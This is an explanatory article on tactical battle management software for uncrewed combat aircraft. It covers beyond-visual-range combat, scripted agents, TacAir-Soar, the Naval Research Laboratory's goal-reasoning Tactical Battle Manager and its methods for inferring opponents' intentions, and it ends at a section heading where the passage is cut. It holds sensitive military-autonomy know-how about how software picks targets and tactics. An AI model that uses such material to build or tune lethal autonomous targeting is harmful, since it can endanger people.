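# Tactical battle management software for teams of uncrewed combat aircraft

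## Air combat at long range and the software that manages it

A tactical battle manager is software that sets and revises the objectives and tactics of one or more combat aircraft during a mission. It decides which opponent to pursue, which to avoid, and when to break off an attack. Researchers have written such programs for simulated pilots since the 1990s, largely to give human trainees teammates and opponents. The software now has a more direct use, because air forces want uncrewed jets to fight beside crewed ones.

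The main American effort is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. A CCA is a large uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters and takes direction from their pilots. Official estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) put its price at perhaps a third of a crewed fighter's. The U.S. Air Force intends to field about 1,000 CCAs, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It buys the software that selects their actions separately from the aircraft.

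### How a long-range engagement unfolds

Most research on battle managers concerns air combat beyond visual range (BVR), which pilots fight with radar and guided missiles at distances where they cannot see each other. There is no agreed distance at which it begins. A modern air fight may still end at close quarters, but it usually starts at long range, and this opening is often the critical phase, according to *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2021). After studying more than 1,450 air-to-air victories since 1965, the analyst John Stillion concluded in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (2015) that sensors, range and the number of weapons carried may be becoming more valuable, and extreme speed and agility less so. Such fights can be large. When India and Pakistan fought in the dark on 7 May 2025, some 110 aircraft took part for about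 an hour, according to expert estimates in a Reuters reconstruction published by RNZ (2025).

An engagement typically begins with two groups that cannot detect each other. An aircraft then picks up a contact on its own radar or receives one from a teammate by data link, the radio network over which aircraft share what they sense. Both sides manoeuvre for height, speed and a good angle, and must decide when to shoot. Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), in their paper on *BVR Gym*, an open simulator from Saab and Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, explain that an aircraft that fires too soon may give away its position, while one that waits too long may become the first target. After firing, the aircraft may have to keep guiding its missile in flight, and the other side may well have fired too. An aircraft under attack turns away and descends, then either returns for another attempt or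 goes home.

Radar has limited range and its readings contain errors, so the software on each aircraft works from an incomplete and slightly inaccurate picture. Missiles are harder to track than aircraft. An infrared sensor may detect the flash of a launch, and software can match that flash to an aircraft it is already tracking, but the missile itself is too small for radar to follow at long range. Scukins and colleagues therefore give their simulated pilots the place and time of a launch but not the missile's current position, so the defender has to evade a missile it cannot see.

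In *BVR Sim*, another open simulator, Sun and Tan (2026) describe the decisions as "discrete, delayed, and often irreversible", and link each aircraft's decisions to those of its teammates. In a hypothetical case that combines these properties, two blue aircraft face three red ones, and each blue aircraft fires at the red one nearest to it. If the same red aircraft is nearest to both, two missiles chase one target while the other two red aircraft fly on unopposed. Nobody knows the outcome until the missiles arrive, perhaps a minute later, and blue cannot recall either one.

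### Three layers of control

Air combat software has three distinct jobs. Flight control keeps the aircraft stable and turns a commanded heading, altitude and speed into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. Tactics, for a single aircraft, means choosing those headings and speeds and deciding when to fire or retreat. Team management means deciding which aircraft attacks which opponent, which protects a teammate, and whether the group should keep fighting. A battle manager mainly handles team management, but often handles one aircraft's tactics too. The Tactical Battle Manager (TBM), which the US Naval Research Laboratory and Knexus Research built for simulated air combat, controls one aircraft but takes its teammates into account when choosing that aircraft's goals.

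The number of possible commands shows why designers split the work. In Sun and Tan's standard scenarios, the tactical program issues a command every 0.4 seconds, and the flight model beneath it advances in steps of 0.02 seconds or less. Each command combines one of 15 heading changes, 15 altitude changes and 9 speed changes with a choice to fire or hold, which makes 15 × 15 × 9 × 2 = 4,050 possibilities. Two aircraft have 4,050², or about 16 million, joint commands, and four have roughly 270 trillion. No program can compare all of those several times a second, so it makes sense to make a coarser decision first, such as which aircraft will take the northern pair of targets, and leave the headings to a lower layer. A program that learns on Sun and Tan's default set-up never has to divide targets among teammates, because built-in logic selects the target and the weapon.

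The split also makes tactics portable. Sun and Tan took a program that had learned its tactics only on a simulated F-16 and ran it, without further training, on four other aircraft types. With a flight controller adapted to each type, it won 45.5 percent of its engagements on average. This is a modest result, but it shows that commands such as "turn left and climb" keep their meaning when the airframe changes. The US Air Force is counting on similar portability and requires CCA vendors to follow a government-owned standard so that mission autonomy software, the replaceable part that decides what the aircraft does, can move between airframes. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes an October test with the same division of labour, in which the pilot gave high-level directives and software aboard the uncrewed jet interpreted them and flew the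 manoeuvres.

A battle manager typically starts from a briefing that covers the mission, the rules on when it may fire, and the planners' beliefs about the opposition, which may be mistaken. In flight, it receives the positions and movements of other aircraft from its own and its teammates' sensors, along with its remaining fuel and weapons and any new order from a human. Its output is about as detailed as what a flight leader might say over the radio, such as "hold formation", "intercept the aircraft on the left" or "withdraw".

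### Writing the responses in advance

The traditional way to produce that output is a script. A scripted agent is one whose author wrote its responses to situations beforehand, and its simplest form is a finite state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and has rules for moving between them. Dantas and colleagues, working with the Brazilian Air Force's own simulator, built a fighter agent with four:

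- **Patrol:** the aircraft circles an assigned point.
- **Commit:** it goes after a target that its radar has detected or an ally has shared.
- **Abort:** it manoeuvres away from the most pressing threat.
- **Break:** its sensors have detected a missile coming towards it, and it turns and dives hard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the author sets the commit distance at 50 kilometres and the acceptable vulnerability at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A teammate's radar detects an intruder 70 kilometres away and shares the track, but the agent keeps circling because 70 is more than 50. When the distance falls to 49 kilometres, the agent switches from patrol to commit and the aircraft turns to attack. A little later the geometry worsens, the vulnerability index climbs from 0.4 to 0.65, and the agent switches to abort. At each step, the program only compares a few numbers with limits set before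 take-off.

Those limits matter a good deal. Dantas and colleagues varied them, along with starting positions and other settings, over 3,729 simulations of two fighters against two, which produced 10,316 engagements. They scored each engagement with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

score = 0.2 × (share of missiles left) + 0.4 × (own closeness to the patrol point) + 0.4 × (opponents' distance from it)

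Here, smooth curves convert both distances to values between 0 and 1. To advise a human pilot on whether to engage, a statistical model predicted the average score of the engagement from 17 facts available when an agent commits, with a typical error of 0.05. The scoring formula has no term for aircraft lost.

A state machine with four states is easy to read, but it becomes harder to read as states are added. If the same agent must also respond to whether its fuel is low, whether its missiles are gone and whether a teammate is under attack, a plain state machine may need 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states, with up to 32 × 31 = 992 transitions between them. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, a problem programmers call state explosion.

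Behaviour trees, which came from video games, keep the growth manageable. The program runs through the tree from its root many times a second, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running". A *sequence* node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a *fallback* node runs them in order until one succeeds, so order acts as priority. In the example opponent that Scukins and colleagues supply, missile evasion is to the left of attack, so the program reaches the attack branches only when there is nothing to evade. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, observe that trees can express the same range of behaviour as state machines. The advantage of trees is that an author can insert a new branch anywhere, because all branches return results in the same way. Designers also combine the two. *Supervised Machine Learning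 for Effective Missile Launch Based on Beyond Visual Range* (2022) places behaviour trees inside the states of a state machine, and its agents check whether a teammate has already engaged a target before they fire at it.

### TacAir-Soar and the cost of foresight

TacAir-Soar, the most ambitious scripted pilot, dates from the 1990s. It ran on Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents, and kept a hierarchy of goals. To carry out its mission it had to intercept an enemy, which required getting close, which required turning to a certain heading. It could also take new orders in flight, and it already did much of what a modern battle manager does. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in a nonstop 48-hour military training exercise in 1997.

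Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, count more than 450 subtasks in the system's knowledge, sometimes nested more than ten deep, and describe a failure that this depth makes more likely. When its rules permit deadly force, the agent chooses between two kinds of attack by counting aircraft. If the enemy has more, it attacks defensively; otherwise it attacks offensively. Suppose it counts two friendly aircraft and three enemies, stores the result and starts a defensive attack. Then one enemy flees. The sides are now equal, so under its rules the agent should switch to an offensive attack. But its stored count is still three enemies, so it continues the defensive attack, while its teammates may be acting on the expectation that it has switched.

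The author could add a rule that deletes the count when an enemy leaves, but would then need a similar rule for every stored fact that a change higher in the hierarchy could make stale, and would have to anticipate all those interactions. Wray and Laird call this work tedious, costly and often incomplete. Their alternative makes the architecture track what each subtask depends on and discard the subtask when that changes. This spares the author from writing those rules, but it doesn't help in a situation for which the author never supplied a suitable tactic.

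That second problem affects every kind of script. Gorton and colleagues, at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describe the usual procedure as interviewing expert pilots, turning their knowledge into a conceptual model, and then turning the model into code. This is slow, and knowledge can be lost at each step. The resulting opponents are so predictable that instructors in pilot training have to control many aspects of them by hand. Scripts do have the advantage that a person can read one and see why the aircraft turned. Still, much current research seeks alternatives in goal reasoning or reinforcement learning. In goal reasoning, an agent detects that its current goal no longer fits the situation and selects another. In reinforcement learning, it finds tactics by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

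### Simulators as the source of evidence

Nearly all the published evidence on battle managers comes from simulation because, according to Dantas and colleagues, real BVR combat is rare and leaves little data, flying is expensive, airspace rules restrict it, and few researchers have access to aircraft that resemble an opponent's. The TBM's developers tested it in AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory manages and distributes free to US agencies and eligible defence contractors. According to DSIAC (2023), a US defence information centre, analysts describe a scenario and its forces in plain text, script how each simulated entity behaves, and can attach outside programs, including machine-learning tools. CSIAC's *Air Force Research Laboratory Innovation* adds that AFSIM can run with or without people in the loop and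 models what each system perceives. An agent in AFSIM can therefore have incorrect information about where its opponents are, and a test of a battle manager needs to allow for such errors.

A simulated victory depends on the assumptions built into the simulation. The true performance of missiles is secret, so Scukins and colleagues based their simulated missiles on open estimates. In their one-against-one scenario, they also let the agent know the enemy's location without interference. The opponent is usually a predictable script, which is easier to beat than a person. Real battles offer only a limited check on simulations. In its review of the reconstruction of the India–Pakistan fight, The Aviationist (2025) noted that officials had confirmed very few details and that some assumptions about the enemy's weapons had turned out to be wrong.

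## How the software chooses goals and plans

The Tactical Battle Manager (TBM) was meant to change its own objective in flight when it met a situation that a script's author had not foreseen. The Naval Research Laboratory began the project in 2013, according to C4ISRNET's *Naval Research Laboratory explores autonomous UAVs* (2017). The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored it under a project named Autonomy for Air Combat Missions. The Naval Air Systems Command and the Air Force Research Laboratory also took part, according to the Naval Research Laboratory press release *NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials* (Parry, 2017).

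The TBM was intended for a fighter pilot leading uncrewed wingmen. The 2014 paper *Case-Based Behavior Recognition to Facilitate Planning in Unmanned Air Vehicles*, an early description by Borck, Karneeb and colleagues, defines a wingman as an uncrewed aircraft that has a mission to complete and may also receive orders from a human pilot. When no order comes, the software has to make its own plan. David Aha, who headed the laboratory's group, told C4ISRNET that this might happen if, for example, the radio link fails or the opposing force turns out to be much stronger or weaker than expected.

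### What goal reasoning adds to planning

Classical planning software takes a goal from its user and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it. It can't change the goal, but software that uses goal reasoning can.

An agent needs to choose its own goals only if its human operator is sometimes out of reach and nobody can specify in advance the right goal for every situation. If designers could list those goals, the agent would only have to look up the right one, which Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, regards as a degenerate case. TacAir-Soar partly resembled such an agent, since its hierarchy of goals was written in advance, with rules for handling interruptions.

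The laboratory's first model of goal reasoning was goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced with an agent called ARTUE. While a plan is running, the model repeats four steps:

1. Compare what the plan predicted with what the sensors report. Any difference is a discrepancy.
2. Work out a likely explanation for the discrepancy.
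3. Formulate a goal that responds to it.
4. Decide which of the waiting goals the planner should work on next.

In one of ARTUE's scenarios, a ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins. The agent then has to add the goals of finding shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship.

The group later installed a similar agent in a small underwater vehicle. If the vehicle detects engine noise during a survey, the agent infers that a vessel is nearby and continues the survey. If the vehicle detects active sonar pings, the agent infers that the vessel is hostile, moves the vehicle to a safe point, and resumes the survey once the pinging stops. Aha reports that the vehicle responded correctly in 25 simulated trials and in six trials in Chesapeake Bay, though the other vessel was simulated in both sets of trials.

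The TBM follows a modified version of this cycle. Opponents in air combat react, so the TBM replaces the general search for explanations with software that infers what each hostile aircraft is doing and to whom.

### The briefing and the shared picture

A TBM mission starts with a data briefing. It names the team leader and lists each teammate's aircraft type and missiles, the initial goals, preferred altitudes and angles of approach, speeds for different phases of the fight, and the distance at which an opponent becomes dangerous. The TBM treats all of this as correct. The briefing also gives the number, type and weapons of the opposing aircraft, but this information may be wrong.

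During the mission, each aircraft regularly receives the set of objects visible to it, with their positions, headings and speeds. The team then pools these sets. If sᵢ(t) is what aircraft *i* can see at time *t*, every member of a team of *n* aircraft works from the union:

s_team(t) = s₁(t) ∪ s₂(t) ∪ … ∪ sₙ(t)

If one aircraft sees opponents A and B while its teammate sees B and C, both can reason about A, B and C. When no aircraft on the team can see an object, the TBM removes it from the current picture but keeps its earlier observations. The objects include missiles, whose positions the TBM knows. In this respect its task is easier than that of the simulated pilots in BVR Gym, who know only where and when a missile was launched.

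The TBM can respond by ordering an aircraft to take one of a few actions. The aircraft can fly in formation, fly straight on a given heading, fly towards, away from or to one side of a target, or fire at a target. The simulator, AFSIM, turns these actions into detailed control of the aircraft.

Several components run in parallel to turn the tactical picture into action. They communicate through five shared data stores, which hold the current goal, the current plan, predictions of what should happen next, any discrepancies from those predictions, and a model of every aircraft and missile observed so far. The software can therefore record an unexpected missile as a discrepancy while the planner is still comparing routes.

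### A goal as a set of numbers

The TBM represents a goal as a balance between several desires, whereas planning software usually represents one as a list of facts to make true, such as "aircraft 3 is destroyed". Each desire is a quality of the situation, and each has a function that uses the shared picture to score how well it is satisfied, from 0 to 1. The developers' examples include the TBM's own safety, a teammate's safety, disrupting opponents' movements, avoiding contact with further opponents, and targeting opponents aggressively.

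Each situation is scored on *m* desires, which gives a tuple des = ⟨d₁, …, dₘ⟩. A goal is a tuple of preferred scores for those desires, g = ⟨pref₁, …, prefₘ⟩. The TBM pursues one goal at a time and tries to bring about situations whose scores resemble it. A goal expresses how much danger is acceptable in exchange for a given amount of pressure on the enemy. The developers also mention goals that target a particular opponent. Presumably one of the desires then refers to that aircraft, but they don't explain how.

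To choose a plan, the TBM predicts the scores that each candidate would produce and selects the candidate most similar to the goal. The developers do not name the measure of similarity. The invented example below assumes Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points:

distance = √((d₁ − pref₁)² + … + (dₘ − prefₘ)²)

Take three desires, in this order: own safety, a teammate's safety, and pressing the attack. The planner has two candidates. A cautious plan should yield (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) and a bold one (0.5, 0.8, 0.9). If the goal is (0.9, 0.8, 0.4), the cautious plan misses only on the teammate's safety, by 0.1, so its distance is 0.1. The bold plan misses by 0.4 on own safety and by 0.5 on the attack, so its distance is √(0.16 + 0.25), or about 0.64. With a more aggressive goal, the order reverses:

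| Goal | Distance of cautious plan | Distance of bold plan | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.64 | Cautious |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.79 | 0.28 | Bold |

Both rows show the same two plans with the same predicted results. Changing only the goal is enough to make a cautious aircraft behave aggressively.

Because the software matches a goal rather than maximising a score, it can reject a plan for exceeding the goal, under the Euclidean assumption. Suppose a third plan would yield (1.0, 1.0, 0.4), making both aircraft safer than the cautious plan does without weakening the attack. Its distance from the first goal is 0.22, so the software would still choose the cautious plan, because the third plan is safer than the goal specifies. A designer could avoid this by counting only shortfalls from the goal. The third plan would then have a distance of zero and be chosen under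 the first goal, while the bold plan would still be chosen under the second.

Aha adds that the desires are weighted by how critical they are. With plain Euclidean distance, a heavier weight on own safety would make the cautious plan an even worse match for the second goal, because that plan exceeds the preferred safety score by 0.6. The choice of similarity measure therefore affects how the aircraft behaves, and anyone reproducing the TBM would need to know which measure it uses.

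### From plan templates to a chosen plan

The planner builds candidate plans from a library of templates written by air combat experts. Each template is a sequence of actions with the details left blank. One of the developers' examples has three steps: fly on some heading, fly directly at some target, and fire at that target. The planner fills in the blanks in every permitted way. With eight possible headings and three opponents, this template would produce 24 candidates. If the briefing's limit on attack angles ruled out three of the headings, 15 would remain. If the aircraft had no missiles left, the template would produce no candidates.

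The planner then simulates each candidate once. It uses a lightweight version of AFSIM, in which simple functions move the aircraft instead of full flight physics, sensors update once a second instead of ten times, and every object is visible. A complete run takes a fraction of a second. Each simulated opponent keeps following the plan the TBM has attributed to it, such as attacking a certain aircraft. The planner takes scores from the simulated outcome and compares them with the goal. Once a plan is under way, the same simulator forecasts each second ahead, and the TBM compares these forecasts with what happens.

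The predicted states can only be as accurate as the models of how the other aircraft behave, as Borck and colleagues noted of the early version. If the TBM mistakes a feint for a retreat, it will test every candidate against an opponent that is retreating.

Aha describes a later version with a larger library, from which the planner could also select cooperative tactics, such as using a decoy or scattering. To make the predictions more accurate, that version included a model of missile performance that a learning program had derived from observations.

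### When the goal changes

When a human teammate or the lead aircraft sends the TBM a new goal, the TBM switches to it immediately. It doesn't compare the new goal with its current one or assess whether the order is wise. The new goal still passes through the planner, which builds only plans that comply with the briefing.

Commands also leave many details to the wingman. Justin Karneeb, an engineer at Knexus, gave C4ISRNET the example "Take targets three and four", which a busy pilot has no time to spell out further. Karneeb wanted the system to recommend better sub-goals to the pilot, and to pursue them on its own only if it could not reach the pilot.

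The TBM can also change its goal on its own, through a component called the Goal Manager. The Goal Manager may act when the aircraft has achieved its current goal, when predictions show that the goal will fail, or when an opportunity appears, such as an exposed opponent. It monitors the store of discrepancies and applies rules from experts to decide which ones matter.

The developers illustrate this with two rules. Both apply when a hostile aircraft begins attacking the TBM's aircraft and neither was already attacking the other. If the distance between them is below a threshold, the Goal Manager changes the goal. If it is above the threshold, the Goal Manager ignores the discrepancy. With a hypothetical threshold of 30 kilometres, an attack begun from 20 kilometres away would trigger a new goal, but one begun from 60 kilometres would not. The TBM still takes the distant attacker into account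 when it periodically re-evaluates its plan using the opponents' latest behaviour, and may then find that the plan is going to fail.

When a rule calls for a new goal, the Goal Manager chooses one based on the briefing's priorities. If the briefing ranks a certain high-value opponent first, the Goal Manager selects a goal that targets it, unless something prevents this. For instance, if that aircraft is out of radar range, the Goal Manager selects a lower-priority goal.

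The numbers in the table can illustrate the whole cycle. An aircraft is pursuing the aggressive goal (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) and flying the bold plan when an opponent turns to attack it from 20 kilometres away. The rule for near attackers now applies, which makes the cautious goal (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) the highest-ranked one available. The planner fills in its templates again and simulates the results. If the predicted scores still match the table, the planner chooses the cautious plan and the aircraft backs off.

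Aha explains that when the TBM detects a discrepancy, it sometimes looks first for a new plan to achieve its existing goal, and keeps the goal if it finds one. The TBM still changed goals often in simulated fights, about five times as frequently with its full set of discrepancy detectors as with a basic version that detected only incoming missiles.

### How much the experts wrote beforehand

People prepared most of what the TBM used to choose goals and plans. Experts wrote the rules for when to change goals and the templates for plans, the developers defined the desires, and the ranking of goals came from the briefing. In the laboratory's press release, Aha made a stronger claim for the design, saying that goal reasoning agents "can dynamically select new goals to pursue that are not pre-programmed".

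The software works out for itself how these ingredients fit the current situation. For example, if opponent 3 turns towards the aircraft while a teammate is in trouble, the software chooses the southern route based on inferred intentions and simulated outcomes, not a rule written for that case. Nobody could have listed all those intentions and outcomes in advance. By Aha's own test, then, the TBM does more than look up answers, although its last step, from a recognised discrepancy to the next goal on the list, comes close to it. The press release's claim is fair if it means that nobody fixes the sequence of goals before take-off, but would be misleading if readers took it to mean that the aircraft invents new kinds of aims.

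The developers used hand-written parts because they wanted a human teammate to find the TBM's behaviour reasonable and predictable, and they judged that this required the established tactics of real pilots. There is also a safety argument, since Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". The briefing was one constraint. Aha told C4ISRNET that it might, for example, allow the aircraft to fire only at targets the commander had marked beforehand.

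McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, use the same observation to criticise goal-driven autonomy in general. They argue that most of its reactive behaviour is hard-coded, and that a good planner could do the job without a separate component for goals. They would give every bad event a cost and make minimising the total cost the planner's only goal. Their planner uses hindsight optimisation. For each possible action, it generates several possible worlds consistent with its observations, finds the lowest-cost course in each, and averages the costs. It then takes the action with the lowest average.

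The difference between this method and the TBM's matters when opponents are hidden. Suppose an aircraft can either hold its position, for a penalty of 10, or advance. In seven of ten imagined worlds the way is clear and advancing carries no penalty, but in the other three an unseen opponent is waiting and the penalty is 40. The average penalty for advancing is 12, so the planner chooses to hold. The TBM simulates each candidate only once and predicts the movements of only those aircraft that the team has observed, so if the team hasn't seen the waiting opponent, the simulation will show a clear path.

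McKenney and Ruml tested their planner on a grid of 49 squares, where a navy ship protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines. Each move added a penalty of 1, losing the navy ship added 40 and losing a cargo ship added 80, with smaller penalties for damage. Over 200 random maps, the planner's average penalty was lower than that of either a ship on a fixed patrol or one that left its patrol to help a cargo ship under attack. Only a planner that could see every submarine did better. The ship also began to patrol without being given that goal.

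The experiment shows that planning alone can produce behaviour resembling goal reasoning. It doesn't show that planning alone is better, because the comparison included no goal-driven autonomy agent. The ship also had unlimited time to plan while everything else on the map stood still.

### The price of thinking longer

An aircraft in combat has no such pause. One of the main lessons the TBM's developers drew was that using state-of-the-art algorithms for some components made the TBM as a whole perform worse. These algorithms often improved their own part of the job, but usually by too little to make up for the extra computing time. For example, if two aircraft approach each other at 300 metres a second each, a planner that takes three seconds longer delivers its plan when they are 1.8 kilometres closer together, and the plan may no longer suit the situation.

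The developers therefore chose simple techniques that needed little computation and could all run in real time. They give no measurements for the finding behind this choice, so it's hard to say how large the effect was. When they simplified the components further in tests, the TBM lost some of its advantage. They kept the design modular so that they could substitute better algorithms on a faster computer. Hardware has improved a great deal since 2017, so the best compromise today may well involve components that need more computation.

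### Goal reasoning since the TBM

The last substantial published extension of the TBM seems to be by Karneeb, Floyd and colleagues (2018), and concerns how it detects and responds to discrepancies. By then, research on air combat had begun to turn towards reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) counted the Google Scholar entries with both "air combat" and "reinforcement learning" in the title, and found 3 for 2017, 48 for 2023 and 38 for 2024. In some reinforcement learning systems, a learned top layer selects a high-level action and lower layers carry it out. The TBM divides the work similarly, but uses experts' rules instead of training.

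Research on goal reasoning has continued, mostly outside air combat. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, reconsider the assumption that software should carry out any order. Their agents have built-in directives, such as staying out of hazard zones, and check each step against them. One type of agent stops when it detects a violation and waits for a new command. Another looks for a different way to do what the user asked, by moving to the safe neighbouring square closest to its destination. In simulations with uncrewed aircraft on a grid, neither type violated a directive, and the second still reached the user's goals where that was feasible. The TBM switches to a commanded goal immediately, without a comparable check, although the briefing limits the plans that follow.

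In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) apply related ideas to civilian jobs such as searching, spraying and inspection. Their simulated aircraft reasons from explicit logical rules and revises its plan when a task fails or it has too little data. They describe its decisions as guaranteed to be correct, which can only mean correct according to the rules they wrote.

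The most recent work also brings goal reasoning closer to its critics' position. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) builds on a model from Aha's group that follows a goal from formulation through planning and execution, and lets an agent defer, repair or drop it. The new system handles all of these stages with one kind of planner, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones and records what each action should achieve. When an action's result differs from what was recorded, the same planner revises the goal. The system still represents goals explicitly, unlike McKenney and Ruml's design, but no longer needs separate components to manage them.

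## How the software infers opponents' intentions and detects surprises

A plan that works against a retreating opponent may be fatal against an attacking one, so the Tactical Battle Manager (TBM) must account for each hostile aircraft's intentions. Sensors cannot measure these directly. The TBM infers them from positions, headings and speeds, uses them to forecast how the fight will develop, and raises an alarm when events differ from the forecast.

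### From movement to a label

The TBM first works out which aircraft a hostile aircraft is reacting to. For each aircraft on its own team, it tracks the angle between the hostile aircraft's nose and that teammate, and calculates the angle's standard deviation over time. It takes the teammate with the lowest standard deviation to be the target. The developers reason that an attacker keeps its target in front of it and an evader keeps its pursuer behind it, while other aircraft don't affect where it flies.

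In an invented example, four successive angles to blue aircraft A are 2, 1, 3 and 2 degrees, and those to blue aircraft B are 15, 22, 31 and 40 degrees. The standard deviations are 0.7 and 9.4 degrees, so the TBM selects A. The method probably works less well at long distances. Two blue aircraft flying side by side 2 kilometres apart are only about 1.4 degrees apart when seen from 80 kilometres away. Both angles then change very little, so a small radar error could determine which aircraft the TBM selects.

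Next, rules from experts label the hostile aircraft as either attacking or evading, with no label for an aircraft whose pilot is still waiting to see what happens. One rule labels an aircraft as attacking if it is flying fast and high and facing its target, and another labels it as evading if it is flying fast and low and facing away. The TBM assumes a simple plan for each label: an attacker flies at its target and fires missiles, and an evader flies away from all opponents and missiles.

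### Comparing the forecast with events

The lightweight simulator that tests the TBM's candidate plans also produces its second-by-second forecasts. Before each new run, the TBM deletes the old forecast because the new one will use more recent information.

The TBM stores each forecast both as the expected positions of aircraft and missiles and as the expected scores for its desires, such as its own safety. One can be accurate when the other is not. An opponent might be 3 kilometres from its expected position while the safety score remains at the predicted 0.8, so the error hasn't mattered yet. Or several aircraft might each be only slightly out of place but together reduce the score to 0.5.

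Seven detectors look for discrepancies:

| Detector | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Incoming Missile | A hostile missile appears that the TBM did not expect |
| Model Changed | A hostile aircraft's inferred plan or target changes |
| Flanking Hostile | A hostile aircraft leaves its expected position and nears the range at which it could attack |
| Expectations Violated | The situation as a whole has moved too far from the forecast |
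| Opportunistic Target | An opponent that the TBM is not pursuing becomes easy to attack, for instance from behind |
| Low on Fuel | The aircraft's fuel is running low |
| Out of Ammo | The aircraft's missiles are running out |

Not all of the detectors need a forecast. Model Changed compares an aircraft's latest label with its previous one, and the fuel and ammunition detectors only check the TBM's own supplies. Each discrepancy goes into a shared store with its type, its priority, the object that caused it, and the expected and observed values. The Goal Manager then decides whether the discrepancy justifies a new goal.

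For example, suppose the TBM has labelled an opponent as evading aircraft A, but the opponent turns towards aircraft B. The label may take a while to change, because the angle to B must stay steady long enough to have the lowest standard deviation. If the opponent is already close, Flanking Hostile may trigger first, because it is based on position. Using several detectors therefore gives some protection against slow recognition.

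However, when forecasts are frequent, an opponent that drifts slowly off course might never be far from where the latest forecast puts it, because each forecast starts from the current positions.

More detectors also mean more interruptions, which could make the TBM indecisive. However, in an ablation study, Karneeb, Floyd and colleagues (2018) found that the components for detecting and handling discrepancies improved mission success.

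### Recognising behaviour from stored cases

The TBM's two labels replaced a more detailed scheme. Borck, Karneeb and colleagues (2015), in *Case-Based Behavior Recognition in Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, used case-based reasoning, which compares a new situation with stored examples and reuses the answer from the closest one. Their recogniser chose between four behaviours:

- **All Out Aggressive:** the aircraft tries to destroy its opponents regardless of its own safety.
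- **Safety Aggressive:** it attacks, but also protects itself.
- **Passive:** it keeps its opponents on radar without engaging them.
- **Oblivious:** it acts as if it doesn't know they are there.

Each stored case pairs one of these behaviours with a description of an aircraft's movements. Five features describe what is happening during a period of time, and another five record how the aircraft has acted so far. The developers set the weights using intuition and early experiments.

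| Current feature | Weight | Memory feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing on an opponent | 0.1 | Has seen an opponent | 0.1 |
| Facing an opponent | 0.3 | Has behaved aggressively | 0.3 |
| In an opponent's radar cone | 0.1 | Has avoided an opponent | 0.2 |
| In an opponent's weapon range | 0.2 | Has disengaged | 0.2 |
| In danger (in radar cone and missile range) | 0.3 | Has reacted to an opponent | 0.2 |

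Current features are percentages, and memory features are either true or false. The recogniser scores the similarity between a newly observed aircraft *q* and a stored case *c* as follows:

sim(q, c) = −α × (Σ σ(w_f, q_f, c_f) over *f* in N) / |N| − β × (Σ σ(w_f, q_f, c_f) over *f* in M) / |M|

N is the set of current features and M the set of memory features. The function σ gives the difference between the two values of feature *f*, weighted by w_f. The settings α and β, which add up to 1, determine the relative weight of current and memory features. A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches have negative scores. The recogniser is supposed to retrieve cases that score above 0.8. No case can do so under this formula, so the developers presumably rescaled the scores in a step they don't describe.

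An invented example shows what the memory contributes. It covers a single period of time and assumes that σ multiplies the weight by the plain difference. An aircraft is flying towards its opponents, but earlier in the fight it avoided one and disengaged. Case 1, an All Out Aggressive aircraft, matches all its current features but neither of those memories. Their weights add up to 0.4, and dividing by five features gives 0.08. Case 2, a Safety Aggressive aircraft, matches every memory but differs by 0.4 on both "facing" and "in danger". Each difference contributes 0.12, and dividing their sum by five gives 0.048.

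| Weighting | Score of case 1 (All Out Aggressive) | Score of case 2 (Safety Aggressive) | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present only (α = 1, β = 0) | 0 | −0.048 | All Out Aggressive |
| Equal (α = β = 0.5) | −0.040 | −0.024 | Safety Aggressive |

The recogniser also calculates a confidence factor, which is the share of retrieved cases with the same behaviour as the best match. If it retrieves ten cases and six of them, including the best match, are Safety Aggressive, the confidence is 0.6. The recogniser returns "unknown" if it retrieves no cases or the confidence is below 0.1. The developers deliberately set this limit low so that the recogniser would return a behaviour even when confidence was low. With one to ten retrieved cases, it can never return "unknown", because the best match counts towards the share, which keeps the confidence at 0.1 or higher.

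An earlier version, which Borck and colleagues described in 2014, had a fifth behaviour for aircraft that defend an area, and gave less weight to older observations. In their example, a hostile aircraft follows a friendly one for two five-second periods and turns away in the third. The recogniser labels it All Out Aggressive. The turn, which a pilot might well have considered the most informative part, doesn't count against that label because the matching stored case has only two periods and the formula ignores features without a counterpart.

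### What the 2015 experiment measured

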